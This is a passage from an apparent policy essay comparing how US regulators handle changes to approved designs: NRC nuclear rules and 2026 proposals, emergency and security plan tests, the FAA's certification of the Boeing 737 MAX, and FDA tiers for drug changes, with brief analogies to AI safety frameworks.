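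The NRC distinguishes methods from inputs. Inputs are facts about the plant, such as temperatures, flow rates and tank size, and operators judge changes to them under the other seven criteria. Methods include the mathematical models, the physical constants and the treatment of uncertainty. An operator that installs a more accurate instrument and enters its smaller error into the calculation has changed an input. It would need approval to keep the old instrument and stop allowing for error, because that changes the method.

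Five commenters thought the NRC did not need to control methods because the safety limits were already conservative. The NRC disagreed, partly because it had just relaxed the other criteria. Under the new barrier criterion, for example, operators could reduce a margin without approval as long as they stayed within the limit, so how they calculated their distance from the limit now mattered more. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted to control methods through guidance, but the NRC did not think this was rigorous enough and put the requirement in the rule.

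One drawback of the criterion is that an operator needs approval to use a new method even if it shows more safety margin because it is more accurate. NRC staff recognized as early as 1997 that better computers would produce more realistic methods, but they concluded that an operator could not judge a change by comparing an old result from one method with a new result from another. The operator had to use the same valid method to analyze the plant before and after the change.

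### The July 2026 proposal

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The NRC followed in July 2026 with a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, and a 45-day comment period. The changes to 50.59 are a small part of that rule.

The NRC has since finished other rules under the same order. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* covers a rule that lets applicants use safety data from government demonstration reactors. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* covers another rule, on licensing hearings. News searches in autumn 2026 found no final version of the changes to 50.59.

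The first change would add a paragraph, 50.59(e), that lets operators use probabilistic risk assessment for the criteria on the frequency of accidents and the likelihood of malfunctions. This type of model estimates how often different combinations of failures would lead to serious damage. The other six criteria would still apply, and operators could keep using engineering judgment if they preferred.

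Commenters had asked for something similar in 1999, and the NRC refused. It explained that 50.59 was built around the accidents a plant's design has to withstand, whereas the risk models also covered much more severe ones. It had also written its guidance on the models for changes that its own staff would review. The NRC now argues that the models have matured over decades of use elsewhere in its work, and that they would make operators' decisions more consistent and predictable.

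The proposal measures risk by how often the reactor core would be damaged and how often a large amount of radioactive material would be released early in an accident. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives the limits. A change would have to add less than one case of core damage per two million years of reactor operation and less than one large early release per 20 million years. The plant's total risk would also have to stay below one case of core damage per 10,000 years and one large early release per 100,000 years.

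These limits are strict, but they do not measure quite the same thing as the existing criteria. Suppose an accident happens once in 100 years and damages the core one time in a million. If a change doubled the accident's frequency, I would expect the existing test to require approval. But the expected frequency of core damage would rise by only one in 100 million per year, a fiftieth of the permitted increase. One could reasonably call this change unimportant and the new test better for allowing it, provided the model's one-in-a-million estimate is right.

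The proposal guards against relying too heavily on the model. The operator must have used the model in an earlier application that the NRC approved, and the model must cover the whole proposed change. The operator must also show that the plant keeps adequate safety margins and "defense in depth", meaning several layers of protection that do not all depend on each other.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the change overall but found that the draft guidance lacked detail on safety margins and defense in depth. The guidance covers the risk models and numerical limits thoroughly, but it says little about how to maintain margins and defense in depth beyond telling the operator to document and justify how it has done so. These are matters of judgment that NRC staff currently check when they review applications for risk-informed amendments. Under the new paragraph the operator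 would make the judgment alone, so the committee recommended that early audits concentrate on these "licensee self-approvals".

Audits need experienced auditors, and the NRC has been losing them. FedScoop reports that the agency has had unusually high attrition and that the White House's 2027 budget would remove nearly 200 more full-time staff. An NRC commissioner told Congress in May that the people who had left were the most senior and experienced. This makes it a poor time to shift work from reviewing changes beforehand to inspecting them afterward, though it doesn't show that the new test is wrong.

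The second change, which concerns methods, would let an operator set up a program under a new section, 50.221, for checking its computer models. The program would have to test whether a model solves its equations correctly and whether its predictions match reality, and estimate how uncertain those predictions are. Once the NRC had approved the program for a particular method, the operator could replace that method without further approval if the new one met the program's standards. More important models would need more rigorous checks.

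The NRC says the existing criterion discourages operators from adopting better tools, because they have to seek an amendment to use them. It notes that the Food and Drug Administration has issued guidance on a similar approach and that the aviation industry is developing a standard. It expects particular benefits for new types of reactor, whose operators could improve their models as data came in. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was less sure. It thought the approach would suit established companies with decades of test data, but that developers of new reactors might struggle to use it because they have so little operating experience.

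I am more concerned about which methods operators would choose to replace. The program would be voluntary and operators would decide which models it covered, so they could adopt new methods where these showed more safety margin and keep old ones where a new method might show less. Even if each new method were accurate, this selection could still make the safety analysis as a whole more favorable than the evidence justified. The NRC could prevent some of this by approving programs only if operators agreed to update related models together, including those where the results might be unwelcome.

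## Tests for weakened commitments in nuclear quality, security and emergency plans

In June 1995 the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to let operators use 50.59, the rule they used to judge changes to equipment such as pumps, for changes to their quality assurance programs. In these programs, operators commit to how they will check their own work, such as who inspects a weld, how much training the inspector has, and which manager the inspector reports to.

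More than three years later, the NRC's staff recommended against this. Travers (1998) explained why in *Partial Granting of Petition for Rulemaking Submitted by the Nuclear Energy Institute*. An engineer can work out whether a new part makes a pump less likely to be available, but the staff doubted that anyone could write guidance for doing the same with changes to training or the division of responsibilities. They also worried that under 50.59, operators could make harmful changes without NRC approval, such as reducing the independence of their inspectors. Having inspectors report to a manager whose schedule they can delay would make them less independent, but it would not measurably increase the frequency of any accident in the FSAR.

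Accident frequencies are no more useful for emergency and security plans. An emergency plan matters only after something has gone wrong, and a security plan protects against deliberate attacks, which equipment failure rates do not predict.

### The three tests

The tests for these programs are in separate paragraphs of 10 CFR 50.54, which sets conditions on reactor licenses. Part 53, a newer set of rules for reactors of any design, restates the tests with few changes in one section, *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information*. The table follows the Part 53 text.

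| | Quality assurance, 50.54(a) | Security, 50.54(p) | Emergency plans, 50.54(q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change needs approval if it would | Reduce the commitments in the program the NRC accepted | Decrease the safeguards effectiveness of the plan | Reduce the effectiveness of the plan |
| The operator may act alone if | The change reduces no commitments | The change does not decrease safeguards effectiveness | A written analysis shows no reduction, and the plan still meets the NRC's standards |
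| Deadline for reporting changes made alone | The next periodic update of the FSAR | Two months after the change | 30 days after the change takes effect, with a summary of the analysis |
| How to get approval | Submit the change with reasons; the NRC accepts it by letter, or by not replying within 60 days | License amendment | License amendment |

The security test covers the plans for physical security, guard training and cybersecurity, and most of the plan for responding to an attack.

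Operators must report changes to security and emergency plans much sooner than changes made under 50.59, which the NRC may not hear about for two years. But they need to keep records of these plan changes for only three years, compared with five years for procedure changes under 50.59 and the life of the license for changes to the plant. An inspector who questions an old change to an emergency plan may therefore have only the summary that the operator sent to the NRC.

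The 60-day rule lets a weaker quality assurance program take effect without the NRC's agreement. It protects operators from slow reviews, and it probably did little harm when the agency had enough reviewers. It looks riskier now that the NRC is losing experienced staff. Security and emergency plans have no such rule, so an operator that wants to weaken one has to wait for the NRC's decision.

### Reductions in quality assurance commitments

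The NRC introduced the quality assurance test in January 1983. According to Travers, some operators had changed their programs without telling the agency, and some of those programs had become unacceptable.

By 1995 operators had the opposite complaint. The Nuclear Energy Institute said NRC staff sometimes treated any change to a program as a reduction in commitment, whether or not it affected safety. The resulting arguments were expensive and discouraged operators from improving their programs. All 11 comment letters from the institute and plant operators supported the institute's petition. The six from private citizens opposed it, partly because they were concerned that operators would use the new freedom to cut safety jobs.

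The staff accepted part of the complaint and proposed six kinds of change that operators could make alone. The Code of Federal Regulations has the same six in Part 53, in addition to spelling corrections, clarifications and administrative improvements:

- adopting a newer quality assurance standard that the NRC has approved;
- using an alternative or exception that the NRC has approved in a safety evaluation, if the reasons for the approval apply to the plant;
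- replacing specific job titles with generic ones that make the person's function clear;
- replacing organization charts with generic charts or a written description;
- deleting text that repeats guides or standards the operator has already committed to follow;
- reorganizing staff, if those responsible for quality assurance keep enough authority and enough independence from cost and schedule.

Half of these are about titles, charts and repeated text, which suggests how literal the disputes had become. But the last requires the operator to judge whether its inspectors will still be independent enough, which is hard to settle by comparing two versions of a document.

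The institute and the staff agreed that the "effectiveness" test used for the other plans would not suit quality assurance. The staff expected it to cause similar arguments and need just as much guidance. They also thought "reduction in commitment" was no longer the right test, because experience had shown which parts of a program mattered most. They planned a voluntary alternative that would let an operator change its program freely if the program still met the NRC's basic requirements and the operator monitored how well it worked. Part 53 nevertheless uses the 1983 test, perhaps because a better one is hard to write.

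### What makes an emergency plan less effective

The NRC has had rules on changes to emergency plans since 1980. In November 2011 it amended them and defined a "reduction in effectiveness" as a change that reduces the operator's capability to perform an emergency planning function. Such a function is a capability or resource needed to prepare for or respond to a radiological emergency.

The draft guide *Guidance on Making Changes to Emergency Plans for Nuclear Power Reactors* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2015) explained how to apply the definition. The final version has the same title (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2016).

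Experts from the agency and the industry had derived the functions from 16 planning standards that every emergency plan must meet. The standard on the plant's own emergency staff, for example, gives two functions. The plant must have people on shift with assigned emergency duties and a way to bring in more quickly.

An operator can generally rename its emergency teams without approval if their duties and authority stay the same. But it might need approval to give reinforcements another 10 minutes to arrive because of traffic, or to change when it starts or stops timing their response. The NRC counts reinforcements as in place only when they are doing their jobs or are ready to take over from the control room, so an operator could not meet the deadline by recording when they reached the gate.

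The NRC treats a change to an emergency plan as either reducing the plan's effectiveness or not, and does not recognize a "minor" reduction. By contrast, 50.59 allows an operator to make a change that adds a minimal amount of risk. The probability of an accident is also irrelevant, because the plan has to work for a wide range of accidents, including very unlikely ones.

An operator also cannot justify a cut just by showing that its plan exceeds the regulatory minimum. Suppose a plan promises 12 emergency workers on every shift and the NRC's guidance calls for 10. Before removing two, the operator has to find out why it promised 12. If it was only being cautious, the cut may be harmless. If the site is remote and reinforcements are slow to arrive, the plant probably still needs the extra two. The NRC suggests looking for the reason in old correspondence, hearing testimony and inspection reports,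 but a reason that nobody wrote down will be hard to recover years later.

Operators also cannot avoid the test by moving text out of the plan. Some moved their schemes for classifying emergencies onto large wall charts in the control room, and the NRC applies the test to those charts.

### A permitted staffing cut and the mistake at closed plants

In one of the NRC's examples, an operator wants to remove two on-shift positions that support the plant's fire brigade. A separate fire protection rule has already allowed it to make the brigade smaller, but changes to the emergency plan are still subject to their own test.

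The operator therefore redoes its analysis of who would perform each task in an emergency. It finds that the remaining staff can carry out every function in the plan as well as before, and that the plan still meets the regulations, so it may remove the two positions without approval but must report the change within 30 days.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adds that this conclusion would be wrong if the operator had left some accidents out of the analysis because the reactor had closed permanently. It based this warning on experience after four reactors closed at Crystal River, Kewaunee and San Onofre in 2013, when some operators made changes to their emergency plans that the NRC considered improper.

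A reactor that will never run again cannot have some of the accidents described in its FSAR, and its operator can use 50.59 to remove those accidents from the report. The operators assumed, fairly naturally, that this also reduced what their emergency plans had to cover, in which case a smaller plan would seem just as effective.

10 CFR 50.59 does not authorize operators to change their emergency plans. The NRC requires them to compare a changed plan with the plan it approved, even if they think they now need less than that plan provides. Used fuel left at a closed plant could still cause a severe accident, such as a fire in the fuel pool.

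The operators may have been right that a closed plant needs fewer emergency staff. If so, they could have applied for a license amendment, or for an exemption if the smaller plan would no longer meet the regulations. Their mistake is easier to understand because the earlier version of the guide was written mainly for operating reactors. The NRC revised it and now encourages operators to call its staff before deciding that this kind of change is harmless. The staff will discuss technical issues and explain the rule, but will not say whether the change is a reduction.

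### When one part gets weaker and another gets stronger

Operators often want to remove one part of a plan and improve another. Whether this counts as a reduction depends mainly on whether both parts serve the same function.

If they do, the operator can compare them directly. For example, it can replace the people who update status boards by hand with digital screens, or install a messaging system and employ fewer communicators. Neither change generally needs approval, as long as the emergency staff can still do their main tasks as quickly and accurately as the plan requires.

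In another of the NRC's examples, the replacement is not good enough. The approved plan describes a full-time fire department inside the plant's protected area. The operator wants to replace it with shift workers who have other duties, supported by a fire department farther away. The operator's own analysis shows that these responders would take longer to fight a fire, so the change is a reduction and needs approval.

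The NRC could still approve the change. It might decide that the plan was less effective but still gave adequate protection, or that the operator had been too cautious and the change did not reduce the plan's effectiveness.

Trades between functions are much harder to justify. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats any degradation of a function as a reduction in effectiveness, so it seems an operator could not offset slower radiation measurements with faster public warnings. The operator also has to check whether a change to one function harms another. For example, if the people who notify local authorities are also assigned to estimate radiation doses, they may miss the 15-minute deadline for notification.

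An operator may be able to make up for a loss by addressing the problem that the old commitment was meant to solve. If the operator of the remote plant with extra workers on shift cut staff there to match its other plants, the plan could become less effective. But if it also found a way to get reinforcements to the site sooner, the extra workers might no longer be necessary. More training in an unrelated task would not make up for the cut.

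Some changes that look more cautious make a plan worse. An operator might propose to evacuate everyone within five miles in every serious accident, regardless of the wind, instead of only the people likely to be exposed. People upwind would then face the dangers of an evacuation without avoiding any radiation. If the operator offered this change in exchange for a cut elsewhere, both changes would weaken the plan.

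The emergency test allows substitutes more readily than the Energy Department's test. An Energy Department contractor needs approval if a change is acceptable only because of a new safeguard, but a power plant operator may judge for itself whether digital screens adequately replace the people at the status boards. Letting the operator decide is reasonable when it can measure both arrangements in a drill, but less so when the comparison depends on its opinion.

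The quality assurance test leaves less room for such judgments. It protects the program's commitments, so an operator would struggle to argue on its own authority that extra audits made up for less training. If a newer standard drops one check and adds another, the operator may adopt it without approval, but only because the NRC has already reviewed that substitution.

The security test is the least clear because the Part 53 text does not define "safeguards effectiveness" or divide it into functions. An operator could plausibly argue that new cameras make up for fewer guards, since the plan as a whole would be no less effective. Outsiders would have trouble checking this argument because security plans are mostly confidential.

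Dividing a plan into functions therefore makes trades easier to judge, but the outcome depends on how finely the regulator divides it. If "emergency staffing" were a single function, an operator could offset slower reinforcements with more people on shift. The NRC lists on-shift staffing and reinforcements separately, so the slower reinforcements would count as a reduction. With too many functions, though, almost any reorganization would need approval. Anyone writing a similar test for AI safety frameworks would also have to decide how finely to divide them.

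### Part 53 and the July 2026 proposal

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Updating licensing-basis information and determining the need for NRC approval* applies the same process to program changes under Part 53 as to changes to the plant and its procedures. An operator may change a program without NRC approval only if the change requires neither an exemption nor a new technical specification and passes the test for that program.

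Under Part 53, companies that are still building or manufacturing a reactor have 90 days to submit quality assurance changes that do not reduce commitments. Operators of small modular reactors and reactors not cooled by ordinary water may base their emergency plans on different requirements, but they still need approval for any change that makes those plans less effective.

The NRC's July 2026 proposal would affect quality assurance and emergency plans. Applicants that met certain conditions could choose a simpler set of quality assurance criteria, with stricter requirements for equipment that contributes more to safety. The NRC would amend 50.54 and Part 53 to match. These changes would not overcome the staff's 1998 objection, because although a risk model can help identify which pumps matter most, it still cannot show how much less safe a plant becomes when its inspectors lose some of their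 independence.

For emergency plans, the NRC wants to offer more flexible routes to a license and remove detailed requirements that it considers less important to safety. It also proposes "Risk-Informing the Emergency Plan Change Process". In nuclear regulation, "risk-informed" usually means considering both how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. Under current guidance, operators should ignore the probability of an accident when deciding whether a change weakens their plan.

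If operators could consider an accident's likelihood, they might argue that responding more slowly to an extremely rare accident does not meaningfully reduce the emergency plan's effectiveness. Allowing that argument could save effort on changes that would almost never matter. But severe accidents are all supposed to be rare, so an operator could make the same argument about much of its emergency plan.

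## Aircraft design changes, delegated approval and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers formally have less freedom to make changes than nuclear plant operators, because every change to an approved aircraft design, however small, needs approval. But that approval often comes from the maker's own employees, who act on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

The company and the FAA have to decide whether a change is minor or major, which determines how it gets approved. They also have to decide whether it is significant, which affects whether it must meet today's safety standards or may keep to older ones.

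### Minor and major changes

The federal regulations (eCFR, *Changes to Type Certificates*) define a minor change as one with no "appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. Moving a reading light would normally be minor, while fitting a new type of engine would be major.

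A maker can get a minor change approved under any method the FAA accepts before sending the agency any data. For a major change, it must give the FAA the supporting data, show that the change and the areas it affects meet the applicable standards, explain how it showed this, and certify that it has complied.

"Appreciable" has no numerical threshold, so people argue over it as they do over "minimal" at nuclear plants. In 2009 the FAA drafted guidance on what counts as appreciable. According to AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* (2010), an association of companies that make modification and replacement parts complained that the draft seemed to add uncertainty.

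The wording on noise is stricter. For most types of aircraft, any voluntary change that "may increase" noise counts as an acoustical change and must meet the noise standards. This wording is probably easier to apply than the NRC's old "may be increased", because noise is easier to measure than the risk of an accident.

### Old standards or new ones

Aircraft safety standards become stricter over time. If each new version of an aircraft only had to meet the standards that applied to the original, a manufacturer could update an old design for decades without ever meeting the newer standards. According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, the agency adopted the changed product rule in 2000 because companies were producing fewer new designs and making more repeated changes to old ones.

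The rule starts from the standards in effect on the day the maker applies for the change. The maker may use an older version of a standard if the FAA finds that

- the change is not significant;
- the change does not affect the part of the aircraft in question; or
- the change does affect that part, but meeting the newer standard would add nothing material to safety or would be impractical.

The older version of a standard can't predate the one in the aircraft's existing type certificate. Makers of airplanes weighing up to 6,000 pounds can generally keep to the standards in that certificate, unless the FAA finds the design change significant in some area.

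A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold. Otherwise the FAA considers the change together with earlier relevant ones, so a manufacturer should not be able to avoid the newer standards by splitting a large change into small steps. The FAA's guidance, *AC 21 101 1B* (2022), has a section on these cumulative effects.

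Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, a manufacturer must apply for a new certificate if a change is so extensive that the FAA has to investigate practically the whole aircraft again. The FAA sets special conditions for a design if it has a novel feature that current standards do not adequately cover.

The rule's wording on how much of the aircraft the maker must examine has changed. In 2000, it required the "changed product" to comply. The FAA (2012) amended the rule to cover only the change and the areas it affects. The FAA (2013) explained that it had never intended makers to recertify the entire product.

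The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined the MAX's certification after two of the aircraft crashed. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) interprets the rule in almost the opposite way, as designed to treat the whole aircraft as affected until the maker shows otherwise. The starting point matters because a company that presumes the rest of the aircraft is unaffected will find an interaction between old and new parts only if somebody thinks to look for it.

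### Approvers on the company's payroll

Federal law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private parties. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a company sets up a unit of its own employees who check designs against the standards and approve them on the FAA's behalf. The company pays them, but they are supposed to decide as the agency would. An FAA order requires the company to protect them from undue pressure.

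The FAA decides which standards apply and which findings to delegate, audits the unit, and issues the certificate. Delegation gives it access to far more engineers than it could employ, and most aviation authorities do something similar. JATR did not object even to extensive delegation, provided that the regulator stays involved and supervises the work.

Boeing's unit of about 1,500 people far outnumbered the FAA office that oversaw it, which had 45 people, including 24 engineers. The office had to decide the matters the FAA had retained and audit Boeing's decisions on the rest. It covered five aircraft programs, with two technical staff assigned to each, some of whom were new to the work.

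Boeing's approvers could not easily consult the FAA either. They first had to try to resolve any difficulty within the Boeing unit. The company's guidelines allowed them to contact the FAA directly only on technical matters, to better understand a documented FAA method, and they then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. An engineer with a vague worry about a design would have struggled to raise it under these rules.

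Unlike a nuclear operator using 50.59, a company with an ODA can issue approvals on the regulator's behalf, so the approvers' independence matters more. Independence would matter even more at an AI developer whose approvers answered to no public agency.

### A 1967 design with new engines

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in June 2012, and the FAA issued an amended type certificate in March 2017. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) counts the MAX as the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967.

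The MAX had to meet standards dating from 1967, from Boeing's application in 2012 and from the years between. Boeing also volunteered to meet a few later standards. About 40 regulations had exceptions.

One set of exceptions concerned warnings to the crew. Boeing argued that the MAX should resemble the previous 737 generation because differences might confuse pilots. That concern is reasonable for pilots who move between the two, but JATR pointed out that some airlines, such as Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737, and that some new pilots went straight to it.

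The MAX had new engines and structural changes to fit them. Without a correction, it risked failing the FAA's handling requirements for certain high-speed turns. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could turn the nose down without a command from the pilot by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail.

### MCAS after its safety assessment

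Boeing's safety assessment covered Revision C of the MCAS requirements, under which the software worked only at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall, when the wings are about to lose lift, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in Revision D. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. JATR found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C.

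Boeing did not redo the assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds because it considered high speed the critical case. Its engineers also did not regard MCAS as novel, partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already used a version of it. JATR thought the MAX version differed enough in function and design that Boeing should have clearly brought it to the FAA's attention.

The team's chair, Christopher Hart, said a relatively benign system had evolved into a "much more aggressive" one. He also questioned whether Boeing had considered what could go wrong when it adapted software written for fast turns to slow flight.

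### One sensor and a four-second response

MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side of the nose, but the software used only one at a time, so a single false reading could cause it to push the nose down. Comparing the two sensors' readings would at least have shown that one was wrong.

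The MAX used the same sensors as the previous 737, and none of its changes affected how they worked. Under a rule that covered only the change and the areas it affected, Boeing had no obvious need to reassess them. But a sensor fault had become much more dangerous because the software now acted on the reading. JATR wanted the FAA to add "areas affecting a change" to the assessment, which would have included the sensors.

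Boeing analyzed sensor failures, but only the worst combination, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives false readings. It had already rated that combination catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. Boeing therefore overlooked a single false reading, which was presumably more likely than two failures together and which MCAS had made much worse. Applying the sixth nuclear criterion, on malfunctions with a different result, might have revealed the problem, because a faulty sensor that used to mislead the pilots could now also move the stabilizer.

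The hazard classification depended partly on a generous calculation. Boeing rated the loss of MCAS "minor" and another MCAS failure condition "hazardous", which meant showing that the second condition had a probability of no more than one in 10 million. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of a system failure by one in 1,000, its figure for the chance that the aircraft would be in a particular range of flight conditions. This allowed a system failure probability of one in 10,000, which is 1,000 times what would have been allowed without that factor.

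The factor came from FAA guidance on flight testing. JATR believed that it was meant for choosing which conditions to test and should not be used to calculate reliability. Much as in the nuclear example of pipe damping, a favorable number had been taken from one method and used in another.

Boeing also relied on pilots to correct an erroneous MCAS activation within four seconds. FAA guidance for test flights often assumed that a pilot would take one second to recognize a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, or just over one degree in four seconds, and Boeing expected a pilot to cope with that much movement. It judged repeated activations no worse than a single one because it assumed the crew would fully correct the stabilizer each time.

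JATR found no studies that supported these response times. The three-second figure dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Unlike airline pilots, test pilots know which fault is coming and how to respond. A NASA study found that even airline pilots who expected an abnormal event took substantially longer to respond than the guidance assumed.

### What the FAA knew

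The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but JATR found that Boeing had spread information about it across several documents and among different groups within the agency. Boeing did not update its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed version. The certification documents would not have given FAA engineers a clear idea of the software's structure, its inputs or the limits on its authority. Boeing may have covered more in briefings, but JATR could not see what they contained.

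Boeing submitted a summary of its hazard analysis too late for the FAA to influence the design, and the detailed assumptions stayed in internal Boeing documents. Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft operating manual for flight crews, so the FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed was not fully aware of it.

The Transportation Department's inspector general similarly found that Boeing failed to tell the FAA about the scope and potential safety effects of its changes to MCAS, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). Gates reports in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (2021) that the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes, and that Boeing did not identify MCAS as one.

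The FAA initially kept the review of MCAS but delegated the final approval to Boeing late in the process (Insurance Journal, 2020). JATR believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot traveling in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to use the switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log.

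The next day MCAS pushed the nose of the same aircraft down more than 20 times while a different crew tried to counter it. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for handling an uncontrolled stabilizer to the flight manual, but the MAX continued to fly.

On March 10, 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. The plane crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in the United States three days later.

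The House Transportation Committee mentions other possible contributors, including alleged poor maintenance at both airlines. But most of the pilots had thousands of hours on 737s, so it is hard to attribute the crashes mainly to inexperience. The first safety issues listed in the FAA's review of the redesigned aircraft, FAA (2022), were the single sensor, MCAS's repeated commands and the extent of its control over the stabilizer.

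### Where the investigators differed

Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. In February 2021, the Transportation Department's inspector general agreed that they had followed the established process, but found that the FAA's guidance did not adequately address adding new technology to old aircraft, and that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations.

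JATR found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for choosing an amended certificate and deciding which standards applied, but it was less sure that the aircraft met all of those standards. It asked the FAA to recheck three of them, including the one on stalls. The team suspected that MCAS and related functions might amount to a system for identifying stalls. If so, its vulnerability to a single failure would be inconsistent with FAA guidance.

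The Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee were much harsher in their report. They accused the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight" and attributed this to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the company it regulates. They took the claim that the MAX had complied with the regulations as evidence against the regulations, since two of the planes had crashed within five months. JATR put more weight on a shortage of experienced engineers and on scattered information. Both explanations could be true, because an agency with too few engineers depends on the company to explain the design.

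The evidence of pressure on Boeing's approvers is also mixed. JATR reported signs of undue pressure on them in the MAX program. The inspector general's 2020 review found evidence of pressure in the delegation system during the same years, but Insurance Journal reports that none of it related directly to the MAX. According to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021), his 2021 report concluded that the approvers were not adequately independent.

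### Bad rules and broken ones

Some of these problems would have occurred even if everyone had followed the rules, and others would not.

| Problem | Did it break a rule or commitment? |
|---|---|
| Boeing did not reassess the old sensors for their new role | No. The rule covered the change and the areas it affected |
| The FAA's guidance on when a maker needs a new type certificate concentrated on large structural changes | No. The guidance itself overlooked software and changes in the crew's role |
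| Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds | No. The figure came from FAA guidance |
| The FAA delegated the approval of MCAS to Boeing | No. The FAA had the power to do this, but used it badly |
| Boeing left its safety assessment at Revision C | Probably. Boeing had chosen to follow an industry standard that calls for a more complete analysis |
| Boeing relied on pilots before trying to design the hazard out | Yes. Its own instructions for safe design set the opposite order |
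| Approvers came under undue pressure | Yes, if the reports are right. An FAA order forbids it |

The weak rules made the lapses harder to catch because they let Boeing decide what to bring to the FAA's attention. Boeing mistakenly considered MCAS routine, which made people outside the company less likely to correct the mistake. The Millstone refueling practice may have escaped review in a similar way.

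Treating MCAS as a significant change would probably not have been enough to prevent the crashes, though there was a case for classifying it that way. Read literally, the changed product rule makes a change significant when certification assumptions no longer hold. JATR found that MCAS had invalidated earlier assumptions about how crews would respond to false sensor readings under certain conditions, but it did not conclude that MCAS was therefore a significant change.

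But the main effect of the classification is to require newer standards, and the MAX was already subject to the latest version of the main regulation on system safety. That version was out of date. When the FAA certified the MAX, it had still not adopted improvements that an expert group had recommended in 2001.

A requirement to reopen the assessment whenever the design changed would have helped more. Boeing assessed an early version of MCAS, and that assessment may have been adequate. Boeing then gave the software a new purpose during flight tests, but the documents still described the old one. A change test applied only at the start of a project cannot catch a later change like this, however good its criteria are.

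### Reform since 2020

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires makers of large airliners to tell the FAA about systems that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA must check assumptions about human behavior before it delegates decisions that depend on them. It also approves new members of an aircraft maker's ODA unit, and supervisors at airliner makers may not interfere with those members' work.

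These provisions directly address several of the failures at Boeing. A company would now find it harder to treat software like MCAS as too routine to mention, and the FAA would have to examine an assumption like the four-second one before delegating the findings that depend on it. But the approvers still work for the manufacturer, so much depends on whether the FAA has enough experienced engineers to supervise them.

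Reform of the changed product rule has been slower. In June 2026, DOT OIG still listed two of its 14 recommendations as open. One was to improve procedures in the FAA group that evaluates how pilots will operate an aircraft. The other was to update the changed product rule to address new technology and exceptions.

Between the crashes and August 2026, the FAA amended the rule only once, in February 2024. The eCFR text still requires a maker to show compliance for "the change and areas affected by the change", without JATR's addition of areas that affect the change. The FAA can ask for more in individual cases, but the rule does not expressly require a maker to reassess an old sensor when new software starts to depend on it.

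## Notification tiers for changes to approved drugs and medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, varies its involvement with the size of the change, rather than letting a firm's own employees grant approvals, as the FAA does. A drug maker that wants a new sterilization method has to wait for approval. For a smaller change, it may only have to notify the FDA and wait a month, notify it and go ahead at once, or mention the change in its next annual report.

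The FDA based these tiers partly on experience. A task force gathered data on how post-approval changes had affected drugs, and FDA staff had already reviewed thousands of proposed manufacturing changes. The agency used both to write guidance that eased approval requirements according to whether a change had minor, moderate or major potential to affect the product. Congress then passed a law on manufacturing changes in 1997, which the FDA implemented through *Supplements and Other Changes to an Approved Application* (2004). Anyone setting tiers for AI safety frameworks would have a much shorter record to work from.

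### The drug tiers

Under the drug rule, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (eCFR, 21 CFR 314.70), the approved new drug application (NDA) is the baseline. The maker must notify the FDA of every change to a condition in the application, unless the application already allows for the variation. It must also assess the effects of a manufacturing change before selling any drug made with the change.

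The tier depends on how much potential the change has to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency, as far as these matter for safety or effectiveness.

| Potential for harm | When the maker may sell the changed drug | Manufacturing example |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial (major change) | After the FDA approves the change | Using a different sterilization method |
| Moderate | 30 days after the FDA receives the filing, unless it objects | Relaxing a test limit to match an official compendium (a published book of drug standards) |
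| Moderate, in a category the FDA has designated | As soon as the FDA receives the filing | Adding a test that gives more assurance of purity |
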